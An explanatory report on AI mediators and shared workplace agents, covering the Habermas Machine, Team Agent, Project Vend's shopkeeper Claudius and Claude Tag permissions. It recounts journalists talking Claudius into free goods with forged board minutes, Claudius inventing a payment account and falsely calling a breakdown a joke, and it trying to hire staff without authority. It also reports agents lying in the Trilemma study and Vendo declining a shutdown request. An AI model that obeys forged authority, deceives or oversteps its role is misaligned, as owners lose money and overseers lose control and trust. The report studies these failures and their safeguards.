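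### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine writes statements that people with opposing political views can all endorse. Google DeepMind researchers built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will agree. The participants never talk to each other, so it works more like a mediator moving between separate rooms than like a meeting facilitator.

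In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, typically in groups of five. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. An AI system wrote several group statements, and the members ranked them. Each member then criticised the winning statement in private. The system used the criticisms to write new statements, which the members ranked again. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

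The software chose each statement through a simulated election. One language model wrote candidate statements, for example 32 of them. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, based on what that member had written. The software then used a voting rule that can compare the statements in pairs to combine the predicted rankings.

Suppose the machine writes three statements about the voting age: one in favour of lowering it, one against, and one proposing a trial in local elections. It predicts that two of the five people in the group would rank "in favour" first, the trial second and "against" last. Two others would rank them in the opposite order, and the fifth would put the trial first. Counting only first choices would produce a tie between "in favour" and "against". But when the statements are compared in pairs, the trial beats each of the others by three votes to two, so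 it wins. If the fifth person had put "in favour" first, that statement would have won by three to two, so the rule doesn't always produce a compromise.

The criticisms gave the minority more influence. On average, 29% of a group was in the minority. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the statement revised after the criticisms. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first about two-thirds of the time.

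### How well it worked

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, a modest lead. The human mediators were ordinary participants who received some training and a bonus for writing popular statements. Professional mediators might have done better. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

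Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this as

agreement = | % on one side − % on the other side |

so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points. That is what would happen if one group in five went from three against two to four against one and the rest stayed the same. In 60% of rounds, participants reported that their own view had not changed at all.

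Agreement did not rise in a comparison group whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. But they couldn't reply to each other, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine works better than a conversation. The rise in agreement may not depend on AI either, since views converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won.

The team then ran a citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023 and covered nine issues. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the assembly heard no expert testimony and the machine didn't check facts,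 so if a group started with a false belief, the machine could have produced a well-written statement that repeated it.

### Objections and use with citizens

Some critics think the machine has the wrong aim. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues had already pointed out that a statement can describe several opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it only partly answers the objection, because the machine still chooses between statements by predicting which ones people will like, and a precise account of a disagreement may be less popular than a vague one.

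In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández studies the idea of democracy built into the machine. He argues that the machine's training data, target and way of combining preferences all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The developers' follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, supports him on the last point. It explains that an earlier version could weigh everyone's satisfaction equally or consider only the most dissatisfied person. The two rules can lead to different statements from the same opinions, and somebody has to choose between them before the discussion starts.

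People also lose something by not meeting. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. The follow-up essay accepts that the procedure largely lacks trust and empathy, but notes that people may write more honestly when nobody else is watching. This loss probably matters more to colleagues, who have to keep working together, than to strangers advising on a policy.

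In principle, the machine could serve much larger groups than any human mediator. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* proposes splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in two more rounds. People could check each step, which they couldn't do if a model summarised 1,000 opinions at once. The essay warns that statements for very large groups might become short and bland, and that the model could misread people who don't write in standard English and so simulate their votes wrongly.

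British councils are trying AI tools for public deliberation on a larger scale. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a €1 million trial in which more than 1,200 residents of Camden, in London, answered a question about adult social care in the first phase. Collecting answers from that many people is much easier than helping them reach agreement.

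## A proactive agent in more than 20 teams at Google

In 2026, more than 20 teams at a large technology company shared their chats, documents and bug trackers with a proactive agent called Team Agent. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, published that September, reports that the agent was good at finding things and counting messages but often misread what a team was doing. One user called it a "lifesaver", while others moved their sensitive conversations to chats it couldn't see. The paper doesn't name the company, but all 16 authors, including the agent's developers, work for Google.

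### The account and its permissions

Team Agent had its own account, so a team could give it the same access as a human colleague. People could call on it by tagging it in a chat, and it could also step in without being asked. The table gives examples of both.

| Kind of work | When someone asked | Without being asked |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs (faults in software) | Add a comment saying that the team had found the cause | File a bug after reading about a problem in the chat |
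| Meetings | Send someone the background documents ten minutes beforehand | Work out from the chat that people needed to meet, and schedule it |
| Communication | Summarise what someone had missed while away | Suggest that people take a derailed conversation elsewhere |
| Information | Explain the steps for deploying a project | Turn a brainstorm in the chat into a project document |
| Monitoring | Write up what the team had learned from fixing a fault | Point out where work departed from earlier decisions |

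Each team had its own version of the agent, with its own memory. Every member signed a consent form before the agent joined. An administrator then chose which folders, documents and bug lists the agent could open by default, and members could share more files with it as they would with a person. Teams could also list the people it was allowed to message privately. Adding the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug stopped the agent from reading it. Whatever someone told the agent in a private chat stayed out of the group's conversations.

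These protections are sensible, but the tag only helps people who remember to use it, because the agent had access to anything untagged in the team's chats and folders.

Over five months, the teams and the agent exchanged more than 41,000 messages. The agent wrote over 11,000 of them, or about a quarter.

### What 17 interviews can show

Three of the researchers, Rida Qadri, Remi Denton and Michael Madaio, interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams in June and July. Eleven of the interviewees were software engineers. Eight had used the agent for a month or less, and four of those for only a week.

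The researchers deliberately chose to interview some people who liked the agent and some who didn't. They also treated Team Agent as a probe to bring out people's hidden assumptions about teamwork, rather than as a product to evaluate. The interviews therefore give a good idea of how such an agent can go wrong, but not how often. A dozen vivid failures among 11,000 messages could come from an agent that was usually fine or from one that was a constant nuisance.

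Some of the authors had built the agent, which is a conflict of interest. The interviewers had no part in building it, and they alone chose the participants, analysed the interviews and decided how to frame the paper. The developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotes, then reviewed the finished draft and helped describe the technology. Everyone still worked for the same company, but the paper does not seem flattering.

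The lack of measurements is a bigger problem. One participant thought their team might be using its chat less since the agent arrived. The company could have counted people's messages before and after its arrival, but the researchers relied on what people told them and left analysis of the logs for future work.

### Drafts, roles and debates

Much of what a team knows about its work is unwritten, such as which plan is out of date, who deals with which kind of problem and when an argument is friendly. Team Agent could read the files and messages, but it often lacked this knowledge.

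The agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. In discussions it cited old or speculative notes "like it's the law of the land", as one person put it. It also compared versions of documents and reported the team's changes of mind as contradictions. One morning, a team's developers found notifications about a large number of these comments and had to stop work to go through them. The agent also turned informal brainstorms into "so many documents that no one has ever opened or read".

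One employee had an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the employee said it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the file. It had permission to open the file, and nobody had told it not to share the poster. A person would probably have understood from "can't wait to show you" that the employee wasn't ready to share it yet. The #NoAgent tag would have prevented this, but only if the employee had foreseen the problem.

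The agent also tagged one team's vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs. According to the researchers, it assumed that because the executive was in the organisation, they worked on bugs.

The agent also had trouble with tone. It took jokes literally, and once sent a private message objecting to the language and mood of a sarcastic remark. When people brought different views to a discussion, it offered to arrange a meeting between them. One participant's reaction was "no, we're doing fine discussing right here in the chat". Another pointed out that such an offer creates a small social obligation, because someone then has to turn down a meeting with a colleague when neither of them wanted to meet.

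But the same suggestion was welcome elsewhere. Another participant was glad when the agent proposed turning a long back-and-forth into a meeting. In a channel with 1,500 members, the agent asked two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread, and an observer thought it had "acted very nicely". In a channel that size, the agent can decide when to step in from the number of messages alone, because a long exchange between two people disturbs almost 1,500 others whatever it is about. In a team of eight, an exchange of the same length may be the most useful one of the day, but the agent can't tell that from the number of messages. The problem-spotting facilitator in the charity experiment raised alarms in more than half of its checks, perhaps for a similar reason.

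The agent's other successes mostly involved finding things. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it brought up one that a colleague had posted a month earlier but that had got lost in the chat. The lead approved it. The agent also found a fault in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried.

Some of the failures look easy to fix, since a team could label its drafts and give the agent a list of who handles bugs. Telling a lively debate from a deadlock is harder, and Wang and colleagues' timing test suggests that even people have trouble judging when a conversation needs outside help.

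### A chat with the agent in it

Even harmless contributions could change how people used the chat. At work, an emoji reaction often means that someone has seen a message or is dealing with it. When Team Agent added its own reactions, people had to work out whether the reactions meant anything.

One participant described a "bystander effect". When someone asked for help and the agent responded, colleagues would assume that the problem was being handled. "They're not helping me at all", the participant said of the agent. In a case like this, an unhelpful reply is worse than no reply, because it keeps colleagues from giving the help they otherwise would have.

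Several people felt watched. The agent had a coaching function meant to encourage healthy communication, and people were shocked when it messaged them privately about their tone. One said they now felt a "need to be super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints. Another had tried for years to keep the team's chat candid and thought the agent had undermined this. Some started private chats without it.

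The researchers say that Team Agent collected and stored data in much the same way as the email and chat systems employees already used. Unlike those systems, it also wrote to employees about their jokes. People seem to have minded the agent's judgement of them more than its access to their messages.

### The price of keeping secrets

The developers had separated private chats from the group's memory to protect people, and some participants complained that this made the agent less useful. One compared it with a good programme manager, who acts in meetings on what people have said in confidence without repeating it. If an engineer said privately that they were close to burning out, for example, the manager would give the next urgent task to somebody else. Team Agent couldn't do this because what it learned in private never reached the group conversation.

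Connecting one agent's memory across several chats raised the opposite worry, that it would share information too widely. One participant did not want what it learned in a 20-person space to reach a space of 1,500 people. Another wanted it to follow a chat reserved for team leaders and use discretion about what it passed on, but didn't yet trust it to do so, and moved conversations about hiring to where it couldn't see them. A fixed rule can't easily replace that discretion, because even the engineers, according to one participant, sometimes couldn't tell which information they should share widely.

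An agent with discretion could create a new problem, which *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) demonstrates with a simulated company. Four employees let their personal agents decide who would work on which task. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, had told friends in private messages that they wouldn't work with Bob because he had harassed them, but one of them would have to. The other agents kept asking for reasons. To keep its employee away from Bob, an agent could reveal the secret, refuse to explain or mislead everyone.

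Of 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 misled everyone by giving false reasons or presenting a true but minor consideration as the real reason, although nobody had told them to deceive. Agents revealed the preference in 71% of cases without any confidentiality instruction, 29% with a moderate one and 1% with a strong one.

Taraz and colleagues designed the situation so that no choice would satisfy every demand, and each agent served one person. A shared agent in an ordinary team would therefore face such pressure less often. Still, the result suggests that leaks may be easier to prevent than lies. If a team lets its agent act on what people tell it in confidence, the team should also let the agent say that it has a reason it can't share.

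Commercial products have to set the same boundary. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent that joins selected Slack channels and remembers relevant information from them. According to Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack*, this memory is limited to the channel. Such a limit addresses the worry about the 1,500-person space, but it doesn't provide the discreet agent the team leader wanted.

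### When people welcome an interruption

An unrequested message distracts its readers. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when working on security or the overall design of a program. If ten developers each lost 15 minutes to the mass of comments from Team Agent, the team lost two and a half hours, not including any time spent on corrections.

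In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested when such interruptions are welcome. They added a proactive assistant to a code editor made by the software company JetBrains, and professional developers used it in their normal work for five days. At three kinds of moment, the assistant showed a small notice offering to help improve the code. The developer could open the suggestion, close the notice or ignore it.

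| When the assistant offered help | Number of offers | Developers opened the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| After the developer had committed (saved as finished) a set of changes | 155 | 52% |
| When the developer's request to the AI was ambiguous | 35 | 46% |
| After the developer had rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% |

Developers closed 62% of the notices that followed a rejected edit, and one said they felt "like advertisement". Kuo and colleagues conclude that an assistant should wait for natural breaks in the work, such as a commit.

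The safest conclusion from these figures is a narrower one, that an assistant shouldn't follow a "no" with another suggestion. The low figure is for offers made just after someone had turned the AI down. Ambiguous requests also come in the middle of a task, yet developers opened those suggestions nearly as often as the ones after a commit, and with only 35 offers the six-point gap could easily be chance. The offers also differed in content, since the one after a commit reviewed finished work and the one after a rejection proposed more of what the developer had just refused.

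Developers also dealt with the assistant's unprompted suggestions faster, taking 45 seconds on average compared with 101 seconds for suggestions they had asked for. The unprompted suggestions were mostly changes that developers could apply with a click, and 15% were example code that they had to adapt themselves, compared with 42% of the suggestions they had asked for. The time difference therefore doesn't show that good timing makes advice easier to understand.

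Response rates stayed steady over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that people did not tire of the offers. But the number of computers in use fell from 18 to 8, and the people who found the offers annoying may have been the first to leave.

Timing is harder for a shared agent because people in a team don't take breaks together. If Team Agent had posted to a chat of ten people whenever one of them finished something, it would have interrupted the other nine. A daily summary that people read when they choose would avoid this. But the developers with the mass of comments found them at the start of the day, which ought to be a good time, and still lost their morning because the comments were wrong.

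### A friend, a tool or an intern

The developers had told Team Agent to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate, and some did. One team gave it a name and female pronouns and spoke of its "soul" (a later section covers the effects of human names). A member of that team trusted it more than something that sounded like a machine, because it seemed to understand them better.

Others couldn't stand it. One said, "I never imagined it was going to try to be my friend", and added that no human assistant would send emojis to keep the boss's self-esteem up. Another wanted an impersonal tool and thought companion-like behaviour at work would be "bad for society".

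An engineering lead once told the agent in a team-wide channel to stop talking. It replied in a private message that, as a team member, it would appreciate getting such feedback in private. The lead was impressed and showed the message to the group, and a colleague concluded that "It has a feeling". That conclusion is understandable, because the message was a plausible imitation of a hurt colleague, but it is weak evidence of feelings. Someone who already disliked the agent's friendly manner would probably have lost patience with it for complaining about being told to be quiet.

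People also disagreed about whether the agent should criticise them. One thought that feedback was a manager's job and should never come from an agent. Another didn't want the agent to be deferential, because a good programme manager tells people when they are talking nonsense. A manager who disliked its praise and human manner still thought its criticism might be useful, because perhaps nobody else would dare to tell a manager that they had behaved badly in the chat.

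*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey at Microsoft, found similar divisions. In it, 1,534 employees rated qualities such as honesty, patience and proactivity on a five-point scale from "detrimental" to "essential". Of these employees, 732 rated the qualities for a human co-worker and the other 802 for an AI. Each person rated about half of the 75 qualities. The researchers then grouped qualities with similar ratings into types of co-worker. The table gives the average ratings for six of the eleven types, where 3 means "somewhat important" and 4 means "very important".

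| Type of co-worker | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Has sound judgement, follows through and keeps track of the task and its context | 4.23 | 4.43 |
| Is available and knowledgeable, and doesn't just agree | 3.98 | 4.35 |
| Shows progress, sources and uncertainty, and gives people information at the right time | 3.91 | 4.23 |
| Anticipates needs, sets the pace and leaves room for others | 3.87 | 3.86 |
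| Takes responsibility, shares credit and handles conflict without blame | 4.29 | 3.82 |
| Connects people, encourages them and cares about them | 3.89 | 3.58 |

Employees wanted more competence and openness from an AI than from a person, and more responsibility and care from a person than from an AI. They also wanted more perseverance and ownership of the result from a person. In 59% of the explanations they gave for their AI ratings on these qualities and those in the fifth row, employees said that accountability had to stay with people.

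Choudhuri and colleagues call a quality "contested" when clearly more than 10% of the people who rated it for an AI considered it unimportant or harmful. Seventeen qualities met this low threshold, including friendliness, proactivity, facilitation and conflict management. Most of them also had many supporters. Even the least popular quality for an AI, one of those in the last row, was very important or essential to 38% of the people who rated it.

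Team Agent's designers had therefore given it several of the qualities that office workers disagree about most. It acted without being asked, coached people on their tone, stepped into disagreements and tried to be likeable. But its worst mistakes with documents were failures to do things that nearly everyone wants from an AI, such as keeping track of the context and sharing information at the right time. Making Team Agent less friendly would have annoyed fewer people but would not have prevented mistakes such as posting the link to the poster.

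Only 10.7% of the 20,000 employees invited to take the survey responded, and the researchers discarded more than a quarter of those responses for reasons such as failing an attention check. The people who rated an AI had in mind whatever AI tools they had used at work, most of which were probably private assistants. People may be more tolerant of a chatty assistant when nobody else has to read what it writes.

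### Autonomy in steps

Most of the people who disliked Team Agent's initiative objected to how much freedom it had on the first day, not to it ever acting alone. One said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space", but added that they might accept an agent that had earned its independence. Another compared it to a junior employee, who starts with easy tasks and gets harder ones after doing those well.

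Some teams tried this themselves. One treated the agent as a new hire and gave it low-stakes work within the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes before anyone else saw them. In teams that hadn't done so, early errors led one person to distrust the agent and ignore it from then on, while another felt obliged to watch everything it did.

The comparison with a new employee is only partly accurate, because Team Agent's success at one task was a poor guide to the next. A person who is excellent at tracking down faults can usually also tell a draft from a final version, but Team Agent could be very good at the first and bad at the second. People also found it hard to tell what it had learned. One participant described asking it to respond less often. It answered "Sure", but the participant had no idea what, if anything, had changed in its memory.

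Trust therefore has to build up separately for each kind of task, and this takes longer than people might expect. If an agent has done a task *n* times without a mistake, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 perfect bug reports, this figure is 14%, so the agent might still get one in seven wrong. It takes about 300 perfect reports to bring it down to 1%. A team could reasonably let an agent file bugs after 20 good ones, since a bad report is easy to close. For something like emailing customers, few teams would collect enough evidence, and a person should probably keep approving each message. If the company replaces the underlying model, some of the evidence goes out of date, as happened with Charlie.

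The researchers recommend this kind of gradual release, and they want the agent's design to support it so that teams don't have to work out their own trial period. They also want each team to decide whether to have an agent at all. One participant, who felt that the company had "thrust" Team Agent upon the team, judged nearly everything it did more harshly. Evidently, the consent form hadn't made everyone feel they had a choice. Another participant didn't remember anyone agreeing to private messages, although the agent was supposed to send them only to people who had. The administrator may have set up the list of those people without explaining it. When every member must sign a form, the last person who hasn't signed can also feel pressure to agree.

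Their other proposals include a code of conduct for agents, spaces reserved for humans and a clear statement of who is responsible for what an agent does. The researchers haven't tested any of these. A code of conduct would be hard to write because people disagreed so much about humour and criticism, and the researchers suggest letting each team choose its agent's manner.

The technical proposals have the strongest support. Office software is designed for accounts that each belong to a person who can explain an action and undo it. The researchers want agents to have separate permissions, and they want agents' actions to be visibly marked and easy to reverse. A button that removed all of the agent's comments at once could have saved the developers most of their morning.

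Somebody would still have to decide who may press the button. One participant compared Team Agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people, and the AI shopkeeper described in the next section took requests from a whole office.

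## An AI shopkeeper that answers to a whole office

In 2025, Anthropic had a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, where any employee could message it. The shop lost money at first, but mostly stopped doing so once the agent had a newer model, better tools and fixed procedures. In a newsroom later that year, journalists persuaded the agent to give its stock away, and it ended up with a loss of more than $1,000. The upgrades improved its bookkeeping a good deal but did much less to help it work out whose instructions to follow.

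### The first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the first trial. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, ran the trial with Anthropic and sent people to restock it. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, order stock, set prices, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. Under its prompt, Claudius owned the shop, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

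Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests quickly, and it refused orders for sensitive items. It was much worse at business. When someone offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, other people wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its steepest loss came when it bought a lot of cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

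Customers also talked Claudius into giving out discount codes, which other people then cited to negotiate lower prices for themselves. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers by one employee's estimate. If a snack cost the shop $2.40 and sold for $3.00, that discount would cut the price to $2.25, and the shop would lose 15 cents on nearly every sale. When the employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced an end to the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

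The strangest episode lasted from March 31 to April 1. Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, then said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after falsely telling staff that it had all been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

### A second trial with a manager

A December follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers the next phase. Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had a customer database, a browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before ordering. New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and losing weeks became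 rare.

Anthropic regards the compulsory checks as one of the most effective changes. They raised prices and lengthened waits, but made both more realistic. Anthropic's view is plausible, but the company kept changing the models, tools and prompts throughout, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Anthropic also says employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent had been no better at refusing.

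Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. After Cash was added, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. The two agents sometimes chatted all night and drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

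A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing and gifts, was more successful. Anthropic says this was partly because the agent had a separate job, which left Claudius to sell food and drinks.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal hosted the shopkeeper for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine, describes what happened in an article that To Vima republished.

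The newsroom started with the old version of Claudius, which ran on Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules while only a handful of people were in the chat, but then nearly 70 journalists got access. One of them exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius and got it to announce a free-for-all, which was supposed to last a day. Another cited a company rule he had made up, and Claudius cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away.

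After a week, the newsroom switched to the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while it refused price cuts and special orders. Then a reporter produced forged company documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Cash's powers and ended profit-making. Claudius passed the documents on to Cash, which discussed them with Claudius and gave in, and everything was free again.

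Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the conversation had grown too long for the model to keep track of its goals. That could explain why Claudius lost track of its instruction to make a profit. It explains the forged minutes less well, because even an agent with a perfect memory would have needed a way to check them. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than its public versions.

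The journalists were trying to break the system, as Anthropic wanted, so the trial doesn't show how an ordinary office would treat such an agent. Most colleagues wouldn't forge board minutes to get a bag of crisps, though they might try harder to get a bigger budget or a better shift.

### Whose word counts

Claudius received orders, claims of authority and the evidence for those claims as text in the same chat. A human shop assistant who doubts a customer's story can check a staff list or phone the owner. Yang and colleagues' formula gives each person a fixed weight for how much their wishes count. Claudius had to guess the weights from the conversation, so a persuasive customer could increase their own weight.

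Claudius could also take one person's word for what a large group wanted. When Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the manager agent, someone told Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had backed one suggestion, and Claudius believed them. It then confused naming the manager with appointing one, and announced that a human employee was the new chief executive. The people running the project had to reverse this.

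A real crowd is a problem too, even if nobody in it lies. Suppose that the agent wrongly gives in to 2% of requests for free goods. If 70 people each ask once, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁷⁰ ≈ 76%

Real requests aren't independent, so the figure is only a rough guide. But one successful request can be enough, because a shopkeeper that cuts a price to zero does so for every customer. Team Agent answered to fewer people, with nine giving it instructions.

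A later test seems more encouraging. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that about 25 Fortune journalists asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms or marijuana, even after receiving a forged letter on hotel stationery. This was probably an easier test than the newsroom's, since an agent can refuse an illegal order no matter who gives it. Claudius had also refused harmful requests in its first month, while handing out discounts. Discounts are harder to judge because they are proper when the owner orders them.

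Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. That was the right answer if the journalist had no authority over it, but whoever is in charge needs a way to stop the agent without having to convince it.

### Failures of ability and failures of role

Some of these mistakes were failures of ability, such as bad arithmetic or lost records, and would have happened with a single honest customer. Others were failures of role, which happened because the agent was too eager to please or didn't know who was in charge. The table shows what helped with each.

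| Problem | Kind | Attempted remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | Ability | Visible costs and compulsory price checks | Far fewer weeks with a loss |
| Promising delivery too soon | Ability | Compulsory checks of delivery times | Longer, more realistic estimates |
| Losing track of orders | Ability | Customer database and reminders | Better in the office, but Vendo still lost orders when it was busy |
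| Giving discounts and free items | Role | A manager agent and firmer prompts | Fewer of both, but more refunds and credits |
| Believing false claims of authority | Role | A manager agent | Forged documents fooled both agents |
| Exceeding its own authority | Role | No specific remedy | People had to step in |

In one example of the last row, an employee reported thefts from the fridge, and Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour. The wage was below California's minimum, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

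The division isn't perfect. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice", but better prompts reduced the discounts, so the set-up was partly responsible. Failures of ability also persist. When dozens of requests arrived at once, Vendo recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference. Lichtenberg reports that it all arrived, barely in time. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune he doubted humans could do much better than the office vending machine now does. He may be right, but he gave no figures, and his company has since gone into AI-run shops and cafés.

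### How commercial agents handle it

Companies can now buy shared agents for their own offices, such as Anthropic's Claude Tag. A team can also build an OpenAI workspace agent once and then, in OpenAI's words, "use it together in ChatGPT or Slack". Both products handle some questions of authority through settings, which a persuasive message in the conversation can't change.

| | Claude Tag in a channel | ChatGPT workspace agents |
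|---|---|---|
| Whose permissions it uses | Its own accounts, with the same access whoever asks | Connected apps, within limits set in the workspace and in each app |
| Who can change its instructions | Administrators and, by default, members of the channel | People with permission to build agents |
| What it remembers | Notes for each channel, plus notes for the whole workspace | Depends on whether memory is on |
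| What needs approval | An AI checker reviews each action, and a person approves any use of their own accounts | A person approves actions that change something, unless the agent's author alters this |

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) explains that the agent has its own accounts because, when three engineers and a manager are all directing it, no one person's permissions would be right every time. Instead, an administrator decides what Claude can reach from each channel, and everyone there gets the same access. The drawback is that a member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it for them. Anthropic says administrators can limit a channel's access to what its least trusted member should have, but also that the teams that benefit most grant generous access from the start, so a company will often have to choose between the two approaches.

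Anyone in the channel can also redirect a task that somebody else started. In an example from Anthropic, Jordan asks for a summary of what is left to do before a launch. Four minutes later, Sam tells Claude to include price quotes, and it does. If Sam had told it to leave out the delays instead, asking first would apparently not have given Jordan priority.

The rule changes when Claude uses a member's own calendar, email or other accounts. The member must first allow this in a private prompt, and can ask to review every result before it appears in the channel. According to Anthropic, Claude is then designed to take direction only from that member and to treat other people's messages as information. This is the clearest rule in either product about whose instructions the AI follows, and it works because the software already has a record of whose account it is using.

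The same principle applies to guests from outside the company. If an administrator lets Claude answer them with limited access, guests can ask it for things but can't approve a request for permission. Anthropic explains that nothing happens if a guest clicks "approve". Claudius had no such protection, because it judged claims of authority by how convincing they sounded.

But access settings don't help with requests within the agent's existing access. Suppose the newsroom had connected Claude Tag to its checkout. Forged minutes couldn't have given it access to another system, but if its account could already change prices, any of the 70 journalists could have asked it to. The checkout software would have needed a minimum price that only a named person could change.

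### Instructions, memory and approval

Anthropic's *Customize Claude Tag* separates standing instructions from memory, and the instructions take priority. Administrators can write instructions for the whole company or for one channel. Members can also edit their own channel's instructions unless an administrator has blocked this, and Anthropic says anyone in a channel can change its memory just by talking to Claude. This is convenient for a team that wants its reports as tables, but a company that wants to keep a spending rule in place when its own staff push against it should block members from editing the instructions and also enforce the rule outside the chat.

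The channel limit mentioned in the previous section applies to only part of Claude Tag's memory. Notes about one channel stay there, but Claude can save other notes for the whole workspace from any public channel, and it reads them everywhere, including in private channels. Claude can't add to these shared notes from a private channel, which protects that channel's secrets, but errors saved from public channels can still reach private ones. If someone in a public channel convinced Claude that the company refunds any purchase under $500, and Claude saved this as a company-wide convention, it would also read the false rule in the finance team's private channel.

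The two companies also differ on when a person must approve an action. OpenAI requires human approval by default for any action that changes data, though an agent's author can relax this. In Claude Tag's channels, a model checks each action, and administrators can exempt particular kinds of work by describing them in a sentence. Anthropic recommends keeping these exemptions narrow, because Claude carries out exempted actions without anyone approving them at the time. Like Seymour Cash, the checker is a model that supervises another. Its job is much narrower, which should help, but it could still miss the same problems as the agent.

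In a group, the person who approves an agent's action may be the person who wants it. A journalist who had asked for a free PlayStation, for example, would have approved the request. For spending and prices, at least, the approver should be someone other than the requester. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes agents that start on a schedule or when another program triggers them. The company has to choose an approver for these agents in advance, because no one has made a request when they start. Approval also protects only the actions it covers. In the second office trial, Claudius had to check with a human before making purchases, but this didn't protect the goods already in the fridge.

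In June, Anthropic planned to add a check so that Claude would act only when both the channel's settings and the permissions of the person asking allowed it. This would stop people from using Claude to read files they can't open themselves, but it wouldn't fully protect the files, because everyone in the channel can read Claude's answers. If Jordan is allowed to see the salary list and asks about it in a channel of 19 people, the software would have to check the other 18 people's permissions too.

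## Names, labels and hidden AI members

In a 2026 experiment, managers were less accurate at finding mistakes in documents when they believed that an "AI employee" rather than an AI tool had written them, but only if their companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. In another experiment, people who hadn't heard that an AI might be in their group rarely recognised it, but its manner still affected their discussion. Since August 2, 2026, EU law has required AI providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, but knowing this isn't enough for people to judge how far to trust it.

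### The "AI employee" experiment

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders described AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart.

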